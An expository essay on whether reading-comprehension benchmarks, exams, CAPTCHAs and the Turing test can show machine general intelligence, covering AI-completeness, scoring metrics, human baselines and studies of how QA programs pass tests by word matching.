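# Reading Tests, University Exams and CAPTCHAs as Measures of Machine General Intelligence

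## What the tests are and what passing one could show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks. Nobody can observe generality directly, so researchers have proposed tests that might reveal it. Among the best known are reading-comprehension tests, university exams and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out. Machines now pass many tests of all three kinds, but researchers disagree about whether passing them shows general intelligence.

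A reading-comprehension test gives a passage and asks questions whose answers depend on understanding it. The passage can be a single sentence. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Asked which object is too big, people immediately answer "the trophy". Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase, so a program that only counts which words tend to occur together gets little help from those counts.

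A university exam tests what a student has learned in a subject. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical physics item among its sample questions: if a 2 kg object moves at a constant velocity of 3 m/s, what is the net force on it? The answer is zero because the velocity does not change, and a student who multiplies the two numbers has not understood the physics.

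A CAPTCHA is a test that a program can generate and grade, and that most people pass but current programs fail. In the classic version, the visitor types in a row of distorted digits shown on the screen, which takes a few seconds and requires no schooling beyond knowing the numerals. Most people who have not studied for an exam fail it, so a machine that passes one is impressive because it has done something few people can do. Nearly everyone can solve a CAPTCHA, and a machine that solves one is impressive because earlier machines could not.

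### What would count as AGI

The definition leaves room for argument over which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation group METR, gives an early version from 1997, taken from writing on international security. It describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra. The journalist George Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that machines had met some of the older definitions years before but still fell short of others.

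Musser distinguishes generality from level of ability, which people making the argument often confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, yet people could ask them to attempt almost anything. An exam mark mostly measures level of ability in the subjects tested.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure breadth as well. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard theory from the psychology of intelligence testing, they divide human cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth ten points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; Astra is newer than both. GPT-5 earned all ten points for reading and writing, all ten for mathematics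 and nine for general knowledge, but none for storing new long-term memories. Reading tests and written exams draw mainly on the abilities where GPT-5 was close to full marks, so a system can do very well on them and still have large gaps elsewhere.

### Turing's game and its critics

The idea of settling such questions with a test goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the interrogator talks with a machine and a person and has to pick out the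 machine. The interrogator can't see or hear the respondents, but can ask them about anything. Turing's own examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764, which the respondent takes half a minute to answer and gets wrong by a hundred. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the respondents correctly after five minutes.

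Machines passed the Turing test only recently. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then choose the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a preregistered test in Finland, judges identified their partner correctly in 17 of 36 games, wrongly in 16, and could not decide in three. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and setting to make imitation harder.

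In Jones and Bergen's experiment, ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system, won 21%. The test did not detect the difference in ability between the two programs, and much of what it measured was skill at pretending to be human.

Levesque and colleagues had objected to the pretence years earlier. A machine that must pass for a person has to invent an answer to "How tall are you?", and they saw no reason why showing intelligence should require a false identity. They also thought the test was hard to mark. Conversations in the Loebner competition, a public contest based on Turing's game, were full of puns, jokes and emotional outbursts and had few direct answers. Judges had five minutes to decide, and two judges could disagree even with a longer transcript. The three critics wanted a test that covers a broad range of English sentences,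 that native speakers pass easily, and that non-experts can grade. Their trophy-and-suitcase questions each have two possible answers and can be marked with an answer key. An interview in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* also noted that a contestant cannot use tricks to avoid answering a multiple-choice question.

They considered the CAPTCHA for the same purpose. It is quick to mark and leaves no room for evasion, but they judged it too narrow, because a program that had learned from an enormous number of distorted digits might read them as well as people do and be unable to do anything else. Exams also come with an answer key or a marking scheme, which is part of their appeal. In exchange, all these tests give up the ability of Turing's interrogator to follow a suspicious answer with a new question.

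### Benchmarks, baselines and validity

A test with fixed questions and a scoring rule becomes a benchmark when researchers use it to compare AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for that ability, and the metric that turns answers into a score. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key.

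Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack it even if the questions and marking contain no errors. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. This is sensible for students, but a language model's score on that exam does not predict how it will do with larger numbers, where such models struggle. The score is therefore a misleading measure of general mathematical ability. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks in their review, 38% took material from human exams or other existing sources, and only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

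A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test the machine takes. Only about a third of the benchmarks in the review had one. The choice of group can decide the result, since a physics exam that is routine for a physics graduate will stump most adults. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that the phrase has no well-defined reference point. That seems right when the phrase is used alone, but the objection has less force against a comparison with a named group on a named test. Such a comparison is well defined, though it doesn't support conclusions about humanity at large.

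### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

People who call something "a test for AGI" may be making any of three claims, and an objection to one often does not refute the others.

People who call one of these tests a measure of general intelligence may mean that passing it is necessary, so that a machine that fails is not generally intelligent. Turing did not claim this for his game. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could lose the game. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, compares passing the test to breathing spontaneously, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. The other tests are not strictly necessary either. An intelligent adult who has never studied contract law will fail a contract-law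 exam, and a blind person cannot read distorted digits off a screen.

Or they may mean that the test is sufficient, meaning that only a general intelligence would pass. The classic objection dates from 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible input. It would converse like a person but only by looking up its replies. The philosopher Ned Block later made the same argument with an imagined machine known as Blockhead. Defenders of the test answer that nobody could build such a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation that a table covering 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. The same article points out that this rules out lookup tables but not every other way a machine might pass without general intelligence.

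The defence also depends on the conversation being open-ended. If the questions of a fixed exam have leaked, a look-up machine that passes it is trivial to program, since a hundred multiple-choice questions need a table of only a hundred lines. An exam can therefore support the claim that passing is sufficient for intelligence only if its questions are new to the machine, and even then a machine without intelligence might pass in other ways.

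Shieber (2008) writes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that most philosophers consider Turing's test hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine passed a full-scale version, refusing to call it intelligent would look like mere stubbornness. These views are consistent if passing raises the probability that a machine has general intelligence without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing this way, partly because he stated his forecast in percentages.

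How far a pass raises the probability can be worked out. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that, before the test, a system has a 10% chance of being general, and that 95% of general systems would pass. Write *n* for the share of narrow systems that would also pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which passes is general is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × *n*).

Suppose 1,000 systems take a test, of which 100 are general and 900 are narrow, and 95 of the general ones pass. If 5% of the narrow systems also pass, that makes 45 more, and 95 of the 140 passes, or 68%, belong to general systems. If 80% of the narrow systems pass, general systems account for only 95 of 815 passes, or about 12%, so a pass raises the probability that a system is general barely above the initial 10%.

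| Narrow systems that pass (invented) | Probability of generality after a pass | Probability of generality after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

The test and the pass rate of general systems are the same in every row. A pass becomes weaker evidence of general intelligence only because more narrow systems have learned to pass. The last column shows that a fail stays informative for longer, so a test can still help rule machines out when passing it no longer shows much. Even when 80% of narrow systems pass, a fail cuts the probability that a machine is general from 10% to under 3%.

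Narrow systems do improve at particular tests, and they can earn a respectable exam score without being anything like AGI. Scientific American (2017) reported that Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, averaged 75% on fourth-grade science exams it had not seen before, as long as the questions were multiple choice and had no diagrams. No system at the time came close to passing the full exam. General-purpose models have since far surpassed Aristo, and GPT-5 gets near-full marks for general knowledge.

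Passing more tests strengthens the evidence, within limits. On the invented figures, a second test with the same 5% rate would raise the 68% to about 98%, but only if narrow systems that pass the first test are no more likely than other narrow systems to pass the second. Passing ten multiple-choice papers is little better evidence than passing one if the same trick works on all of them. For Turing's game, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives more weight to long sessions, repeated many times against skilled and varied opponents, than to a single short success.

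The same distinction helps with the current dispute over whether AGI is already here. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it is in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence. He is right, but success has to entail general intelligence only if the test is meant to be sufficient, and by his own account Chen and colleagues offer success on the Turing test as evidence. To challenge that evidence, a critic has to show that a system without general intelligence could plausibly have earned the same results.

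## The argument that reading or recognising letters requires general intelligence

Passing a test is strong evidence of general intelligence only if few narrow systems could pass it. Researchers thought that some tasks were beyond any narrow system. On this view, a machine would need general intelligence to understand a paragraph, or to tell an A from an H, as flexibly as people do, even though each looks like a small, separate skill.

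Such a task is called "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo proposed in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete because a finished grid is quick to check, and a program can quickly translate any other problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting classes into a timetable, into a Sudoku. A fast method for Sudoku would therefore give a fast method for all those problems.

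The computer scientist Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, quotes an early definition of an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence. The definition comes from the 1991 Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, which gives two examples: building a system that can see as well as a person, and building one that can understand and speak a language as well as a person. By 1991 every attempt at either had failed because of the amount of context the task seemed to need, though both problems may look self-contained.

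The 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* listed language as an AI-complete area for a similar reason. Understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. In the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, for example, a reader has to know that big things do not fit into small containers to work out what "it" refers to. The next sentence may depend on a fact about illness or debt, so nobody can say in advance which subjects a language system could do without.

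The conclusion goes further than the premise, because a system can know facts about everything without being able to do everything. GPT-5 did well on general knowledge but could not store new long-term memories. Other items on the list require general intelligence almost by definition. Vision requires it only if we take "interpreting" an image "broadly enough". Finding the guests' faces in a wedding photograph does not take general intelligence, though explaining why they are crying may well do so.

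### Turning any problem into a question

Yampolskiy replaced these informal reasons with a definition. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. People can solve it.
2. Some program can convert every other problem that people can solve into it in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length.

To make "people can solve it" precise, he imagines a Human Oracle, a function that takes a string of text or data and returns a human answer. One version has every ability of every human, and another gives the average answer of all human minds. A machine that matched the first version would outdo any individual person and so would be well beyond AGI.

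Question answering at a human level meets the first condition by definition. To see how it meets the second, suppose the problem is to judge from a photograph whether a child is about to fall off a chair. A program writes the photograph out as a string of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and adds the question "These numbers encode a picture. Is the child about to fall?" The question-answering machine replies "yes" or "no", and the program returns that reply as the solution. Apart from the answering, all this is copying, and the copying time grows in proportion to the size of the photograph. The same procedure works for translating a poem or planning a dinner. A machine that could answer any question people can answer would therefore solve every human-solvable problem that can be written down.

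In his own proof, Yampolskiy first shows that an interrogator could pose any problem that humans can solve as a question in a Turing test, and then that a question-answering machine could answer the questions. He extends the proof to speech understanding by passing the written questions through text-to-speech software.

The reduction works, but its result nearly follows from the definition. It is surprising that a timetabling problem can be translated into Sudoku, whose rules mention only digits and boxes, whereas a definition that includes "any question that people can answer" already covers everything. The machine that answers the questions must also still do all the hard work, and the reduction doesn't show how to build it.

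It is more informative about tasks that fail the second condition. Yampolskiy's example is chess. A starting position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information, so nobody could encode the photograph of the child as a chess problem. Chess programs did surpass every human player without being able to do much else.

An earlier formal attempt, *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007), described a human-assisted Turing machine, an idealised computer that can consult a person. It classified problems by how much of the work the computer and the person each do. In more realistic versions of the model, the person takes time to answer, makes mistakes, or does better when paid. Shahaf and Amir wanted to measure progress across AI as a whole instead of separately for each problem.

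### What makes an A an A

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar claim about letters. *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), a post by Vicarious, a company that built a letter-reading program, quotes him as writing that a program would need "full-scale artificial intelligence" to handle letterforms as flexibly as people do. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) attributes to his 1985 writing the slightly weaker view that recognising characters in all the ways people do involves most, if not all, of AI's fundamental challenges.

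An earlier article, Hofstadter's *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982), contains much of the reasoning but not the sentence about full-scale intelligence. Hofstadter was replying to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose program Metafont drew letters according to adjustable settings, or "knobs". Knuth had printed Psalm 23 with 28 knobs turning slightly from one character to the next, so that the type drifts from an old-fashioned style to a modern one. Hofstadter took seriously Knuth's passing question of whether anybody needed a font a quarter of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica. He argued that if a program could blend any two typefaces, all typefaces would have to share a single set of knobs, and each possible A would correspond to some setting of those knobs.

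He argued that no such machine could exist, because it would have to produce every A and nothing but As. Producing every A is easy on its own. A program that prints all possible patterns of dots will eventually print every A, along with other letters and pictures. The hard part is writing a filter that keeps only the As, and such a filter would be a letter reader.

A geometric rule cannot serve as the filter. The A of the typeface Stop seems to break both parts of one suggested rule, that every capital A is closed at the top and open at the bottom, and other As have no crossbar or several. Hofstadter proposed that readers look for "roles", such as that of the crossbar, which very different strokes can fill more or less well. They also compare rival letters, so a shape counts as an h partly because it makes a poor k. He compared this to the way a jury maps a new case onto old ones, drawing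 on a range of experience that no list of rules could replace. This comparison links letter recognition to general intelligence. If people recognise a strange new A with the same ability that they use to judge a new legal case, a program without that ability will eventually meet an A it cannot read.

Hofstadter's claim that no finite recipe can capture the letter A does not establish that recognising letters requires general intelligence. He borrowed the idea from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved, and he called the comparison a metaphor. He also applied the limit to living things as well as machines, so it cannot explain why people read letters better than programs do. Zender (2026), in *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, an editorial for a reprint of Hofstadter's article, draws the lesson that machines are limited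 by being machines. Hofstadter was less pessimistic. He thought a program could design typefaces, and he expected its taste to surprise its programmers.

Neural networks have since done much of what Hofstadter doubted. *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022), a look back at his essays, notes that networks can learn to recognise letters and blend fonts, using millions or billions of learned parameters where Knuth used 28 set by hand. By 2012 the best networks misread only 0.2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, which was very close to human performance. Those networks could only classify digits, but general-purpose models can now read print and handwriting as well as do many other tasks.

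*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* objects that equal scores on MNIST do not mean that people and networks learn the same way, because people "learn a lot more from a lot less". That is a good reason to test how quickly a machine learns an unfamiliar alphabet, but a narrow program still matched people at reading digits. Vicarious likewise considered its own program, which could read the distorted text in CAPTCHAs, far from meeting Hofstadter's challenge.

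The linguist Geoffrey Sampson suggested in 1983 how Knuth and Hofstadter could both be right. *Letter & Spirit* (Dexter Sinister, 2012) recounts his argument that letters can be a closed system for one purpose and an open-ended one for another. MNIST is closed, with ten possible answers and one style of image, while the set of As that designers might draw in future is open.

Hofstadter later worked with a closed version of the problem. In *Letter Spirit*, Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) set out to write a program that would look at a few letters and design the rest of the alphabet in the same style. Full typefaces proved too hard, and much of their detail had little to do with the concepts that interested the two researchers, so they built their letters from 56 short line segments on a grid of 21 points. People still designed hundreds of versions of each letter on this grid. But each segment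 is either on or off, so the grid allows only 2^56 patterns, about 72 quadrillion, and a very long list could in principle include every A among them.

### From any question to a hundred questions

Yampolskiy thought that AI-complete problems would make good tests of whether a machine had reached human-level intelligence, and in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2012) he proposed a "SuperCAPTCHA" built on one. However, any actual test, including a benchmark, contains only a finite part of the problem. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, for example, but a booklet of 100 printed Sudokus is not, because a list of the answers is enough to complete it.

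The photograph example shows why the argument fails. The conversion worked because the user could choose the question. A benchmark's questions are fixed in advance, so nobody can use it to ask about the child on the chair. Chess is not AI-complete, for much the same reason. By Yampolskiy's own criterion, then, no fixed benchmark is AI-complete, and passing one does not show that a machine can solve anything else.

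Yampolskiy came close to this point when he discussed Watson, the IBM program that beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He wrote that a question-answering machine could pass the Turing test only if questions could draw on earlier ones, since Watson could already handle stand-alone questions. This distinction seems slightly off, because an interrogator could paste an entire conversation into one stand-alone question. Watson's task was manageable because the clues were short and the answers were usually a name or a phrase. Today's models handle much longer and more varied questions, but a high score on a fixed set of them still measures performance only on that set.

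A larger sample helps only up to a point. Suppose examiners draw 100 questions at random from a large pool and a machine answers all of them correctly. A machine that fails 3% of the pool would get a perfect score only about one time in twenty, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05, so the examiners can be fairly confident that the machine can answer nearly everything in the pool. But nobody can draw at random from all the questions that people can answer. Exam questions come from a syllabus, and reading tests use certain kinds of passage. The results support conclusions about similar questions, but broader conclusions need further evidence.

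A system can become very useful at a supposedly AI-complete task without handling every case. Yampolskiy listed machine translation among the problems that were probably AI-complete, yet millions of people used dedicated translation programs before general-purpose models were used for the task. He classed programming as "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, because one possible assignment is to write a program that replies to a remark as an average person would. In 2012 no program could write software from a plain description outside strictly restricted domains. Models now do so routinely, and often complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Neither development refutes the formal argument, which concerns every possible text and assignment.

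The argument is more useful for interpreting failures. If a machine reliably fails to answer a question that people can answer, it has not solved the unbounded problem, however many benchmarks it has passed. GPT-5's full marks for reading are therefore compatible with the claim that complete language understanding requires general intelligence. For example, someone in a long correspondence may ask about a remark from last month, and a system that stores no new long-term memories cannot answer unless it is given the old messages again. Standard reading tests do not detect this limitation because they print the passage next to the question.

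Developers can build a narrow system around a known format, but doing so is much harder when nobody has thought of the questions yet. This is a reason to prefer tests in which the examiner chooses questions freely and late.

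## How reading-comprehension tests work and how they can be passed without reading

The best-known reading-comprehension benchmark is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a paragraph about the weather containing the phrase "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause, not a place.

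Every answer in SQuAD is a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph, so a program only has to pick out where the answer starts and ends rather than write its own.

Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions. They had about four minutes to ask up to five questions about a paragraph and highlight the answers. They were told to use their own words and could not copy and paste, because a question that repeats the paragraph's wording is easy to match to the right sentence. At least two more workers then highlighted their own answers to each question set aside for testing, so most of these questions have several acceptable answers.

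### Marking an answer

Under exact match, the stricter of SQuAD's two metrics, an answer scores 1 if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. If the reference answer is "the University of Tokyo", a program that answers "Tokyo University" scores 0, although a human marker would accept it.

The other metric, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of words in the program's answer that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of words in the reference that also occur in the program's answer:

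F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Both words of "Tokyo University" occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2, or 1. The reference has three words without "the", and the program found two of them, so recall is 2/3. F1 is therefore (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3), which is 0.8. When a question has several reference answers, the software keeps the highest F1. It then averages the F1 scores over all questions.

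Neither metric measures meaning. F1 ignores word order, so "Cambridge to Oxford" gets full marks when the reference is "Oxford to Cambridge". If the reference is "not guilty", the answer "guilty" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it gets an F1 of 0.67 even though it reverses the verdict. Researchers accept such errors because the marking is instant and free, and hope that they roughly cancel out over thousands of questions. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of language-model benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

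### What the designers wanted to rule out

The idea of testing machines on a text predates these benchmarks. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, describes a 1988 address in which the computer scientist Raj Reddy set goals for the next thirty years. One was a machine that could read a first-year physics textbook and answer questions about its chapters. Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, cite a 1996 version in which the machine reads one chapter and answers the questions at the end. In early attempts, the machines did not have to read at all, because researchers typed in the textbook's contents, and even the questions, in a form the program could already use.

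Current models can answer end-of-chapter physics questions, but their training data contains so much physics that a correct answer does not show they learned anything from the chapter. *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013) addressed this problem by using fiction. Crowd workers wrote 500 short stories with four multiple-choice questions each. General knowledge does not reveal what an invented character did, so the answer is usually only in the story. The stories also include only things a young child would understand.

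MCTest was too small to train the neural networks of the time, which is one reason Rajpurkar and colleagues collected more than 100,000 questions. They also dropped the multiple-choice options, so a program had to choose among all the spans in a paragraph and could not work by elimination. A simple program that searched the paragraph for the question's words got an F1 of only about 20%.

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, still thought that word matching could solve too many of these questions, since the answers came directly from the passage. They built a benchmark from English exams that teachers in China had written for pupils aged 12 to 18. It has 97,687 questions with four options each, and the options need not use any words from the passage. One question is how many hours a day a park is open. The answer is nine, but the passage gives only the opening hours, 8 am to 5 pm. Crowd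 workers judged that 59.2% of a sample of RACE questions needed some reasoning, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD in an earlier analysis.

Levesque and colleagues created the trophy-and-suitcase sentences of the Winograd Schema Challenge in response to programs that only count words. Clark and Etzioni objected that such a uniform format encourages specialised methods that are of little use elsewhere. They also thought that people who invent common-sense questions tend to test their own idea of common sense and overlook other kinds.

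SuperGLUE, from 2019, was a response to programs that did well on only one kind of task. It averages scores on eight language tasks, including questions about short passages and a set of Winograd sentences. Its designers chose tasks hard for the programs of the day, because programs had overtaken people on its predecessor, GLUE, in about a year. Programs overtook people on SuperGLUE in less than two years.

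| Test | Human baseline | When machines reached it |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (2016) | 82.3% exact match, 91.2% F1 | January 2018 for exact match, later that year for F1 |
| RACE (2017) | 73.3% (crowd workers) | By March 2019 |
| Winograd schemas (2012) | Between about 92% and 96% | Close to it in 2019, with 90% |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | 89.8 (average over the tasks) | January 2021 |

These results are old. Most of the programs that produced them had trained on thousands of examples of the same task, whereas GPT-5, which got full marks for reading, is a general-purpose model.

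### Whose score is the human baseline?

A program that beats the human baseline on SQuAD has not necessarily beaten a careful reader. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the baseline from crowd workers' answers rather than by having people sit the test as an exam. They treated the second answer to each question as the human attempt and marked it against the other workers' answers, which gave scores of 77.0% for exact match and 86.8% for F1 on the test questions.

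Most of the lost marks came from disagreement about how much text to include in an answer. One worker highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", which scores zero on exact match and 0.67 on F1. Workers were paid $9 an hour, and the recommended pace was five questions in two minutes. The baseline therefore largely measures how often hurried people highlight the same words. A program trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn how much text workers usually highlight, and so score higher without understanding the text any better.

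The human score also depends on how it is measured. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the higher figures in the table, 82.3% and 91.2%, which became the usual ones. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark, used another method and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%. SQuAD's designers had measured 90.5% on a different portion of the questions. The best published program at the time scored 77.8%, about three points below the first estimate and almost thirteen below the second.

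RACE has two figures for human performance that are even further apart. Crowd workers answered 500 of its questions and got about 85% of the middle-school ones and 70% of the high-school ones right, or 73.3% overall. Lai and colleagues suspected that some workers had not read the long passages carefully, so they checked the questions themselves. They found that 94.5% were unambiguous and had a correct answer, and called this the ceiling of human performance, the score of a reader who never makes a mistake. *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension* (2019) reported 73.5%, just above the crowd workers but 21 points below the ceiling. Later programs passed 90% in 2020, well above the crowd workers' score.

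### Taking away the passage or the question

If answering a question requires reading the passage, a program that cannot see the passage should do no better than guessing. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this on five popular benchmarks by changing the data but not the design of the programs. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. In the passage-only version, they kept the passage and its answer but replaced the question with one from elsewhere. They then trained and tested the programs on the altered data and compared the scores with those on the original benchmarks.

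| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| CNN news stories | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What (news stories) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

In the Children's Book Test, a program is given twenty sentences of a story and must fill in a word missing from the twenty-first. When the missing word was a verb, the program did slightly better without the story. The rest of a sentence is often enough to show which verb fits. When the missing word was a name, one program did about as well with only the last of the twenty sentences (22.8%) as with all of them (22.6%).

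On Who-did-What, a program has to pick which person in a news article fills the gap in a sentence from another article about the same event. Guessing at random would score about 32%, yet a program that was not given the question got 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. CNN's designers had replaced the names with codes, which may be why scores on CNN fell much further. The worst results came from bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with short artificial stories. On 14 of the tasks, a program given only the passage scored above 50%, and on one task a program given only the question got 91%, against 93% with both.

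These experiments set a lower bound on how many answers can be guessed without the passage. If one program scores 55.7% from the questions alone, a better one might find more clues and score higher. The experiments do not show how a program behaves when it has the passage, which it might use properly even if it could have answered without it.

RACE had similar problems, even though teachers had written its questions. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, trained BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, on five multiple-choice benchmarks including RACE and MCTest. BERT still did unexpectedly well when they removed parts of the input or shuffled its words. They concluded that it mainly learned which keywords went with right answers, and that it did not need word order to do so. The answer options can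 also contain clues. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, describe a contest on school science questions with no passage. The winner estimated that text search alone would have scored about 55%, and cues such as the length and form of the options helped to raise this to 59.3%.

In Kaushik and Lipton's experiment on SQuAD, a program without the paragraph had an F1 of 4%, while one with the paragraph had 79.1%, so the second program must have been using the paragraph. But it could have been just looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. Taking away the paragraph cannot detect this shallow method, because the method needs the paragraph too.

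### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, found a way to detect it. They left the question and its answer alone and added one sentence to the end of the paragraph. The new sentence shared many words with the question but did not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their procedure went as follows:

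1. Software changed some of the important words, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign".
2. It picked a false answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and others threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that contradicted the right answer.

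Someone who understands the paragraph can ignore the added text, because it concerns a different network and a different market. A program that looks for matching words finds many of them there. The experiment therefore distinguishes understanding from word matching, which the earlier one could not do.

Adding a misleading sentence to each paragraph lowered the average F1 of sixteen published programs from 75.4% to 36.4%. In four programs analyzed more closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. The programs were most likely to still answer correctly when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph word for word, because the original text was then a closer match than the added sentence.

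Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but part of that drop probably comes from the scoring method rather than from the same weakness. Jia and Liang had up to five added sentences for each question and counted only the one that produced the worst answer. People make occasional slips, so the worst of five attempts will look bad even if the added sentences have no effect. When they used a single sentence picked at random, human F1 fell only about three points, to 89.2%, while the average for the sixteen programs still fell almost thirty points, to about 47%.

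Jia and Liang's experiment is fair even though nobody plants decoys in Wikipedia, because ordinary documents are full of wrong answers that resemble the right one. A company's annual report gives revenue for two years and several regions, and a program that picks the wrong figure because the wording is similar has made the same mistake that the experiment provoked.

They also tried to fix this weakness by training one of the programs on paragraphs with added sentences. Its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, nearly its score on ordinary paragraphs. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different false answers, the score dropped to 39.2%. The program had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few familiar names. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a more careful version of this training, which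 put many kinds of false answers at random places in the paragraph. Even then, the programs needed extra information about which words were opposites before they could handle added sentences that used antonyms.

### Later tests

Researchers responded by designing tests on which the known shortcuts would fail. The clearest example is SQuAD 2.0 (2018), which, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021), adds 53,775 questions whose answers are not in the paragraph. A program that always returns the best-matching span gets every one of these wrong. To get them right, a program has to detect when a sentence is about the right subject but does not contain the answer. Jia and Liang's decoys tested much the same skill. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) treats both the decoys and the unanswerable questions as tests of overconfidence.

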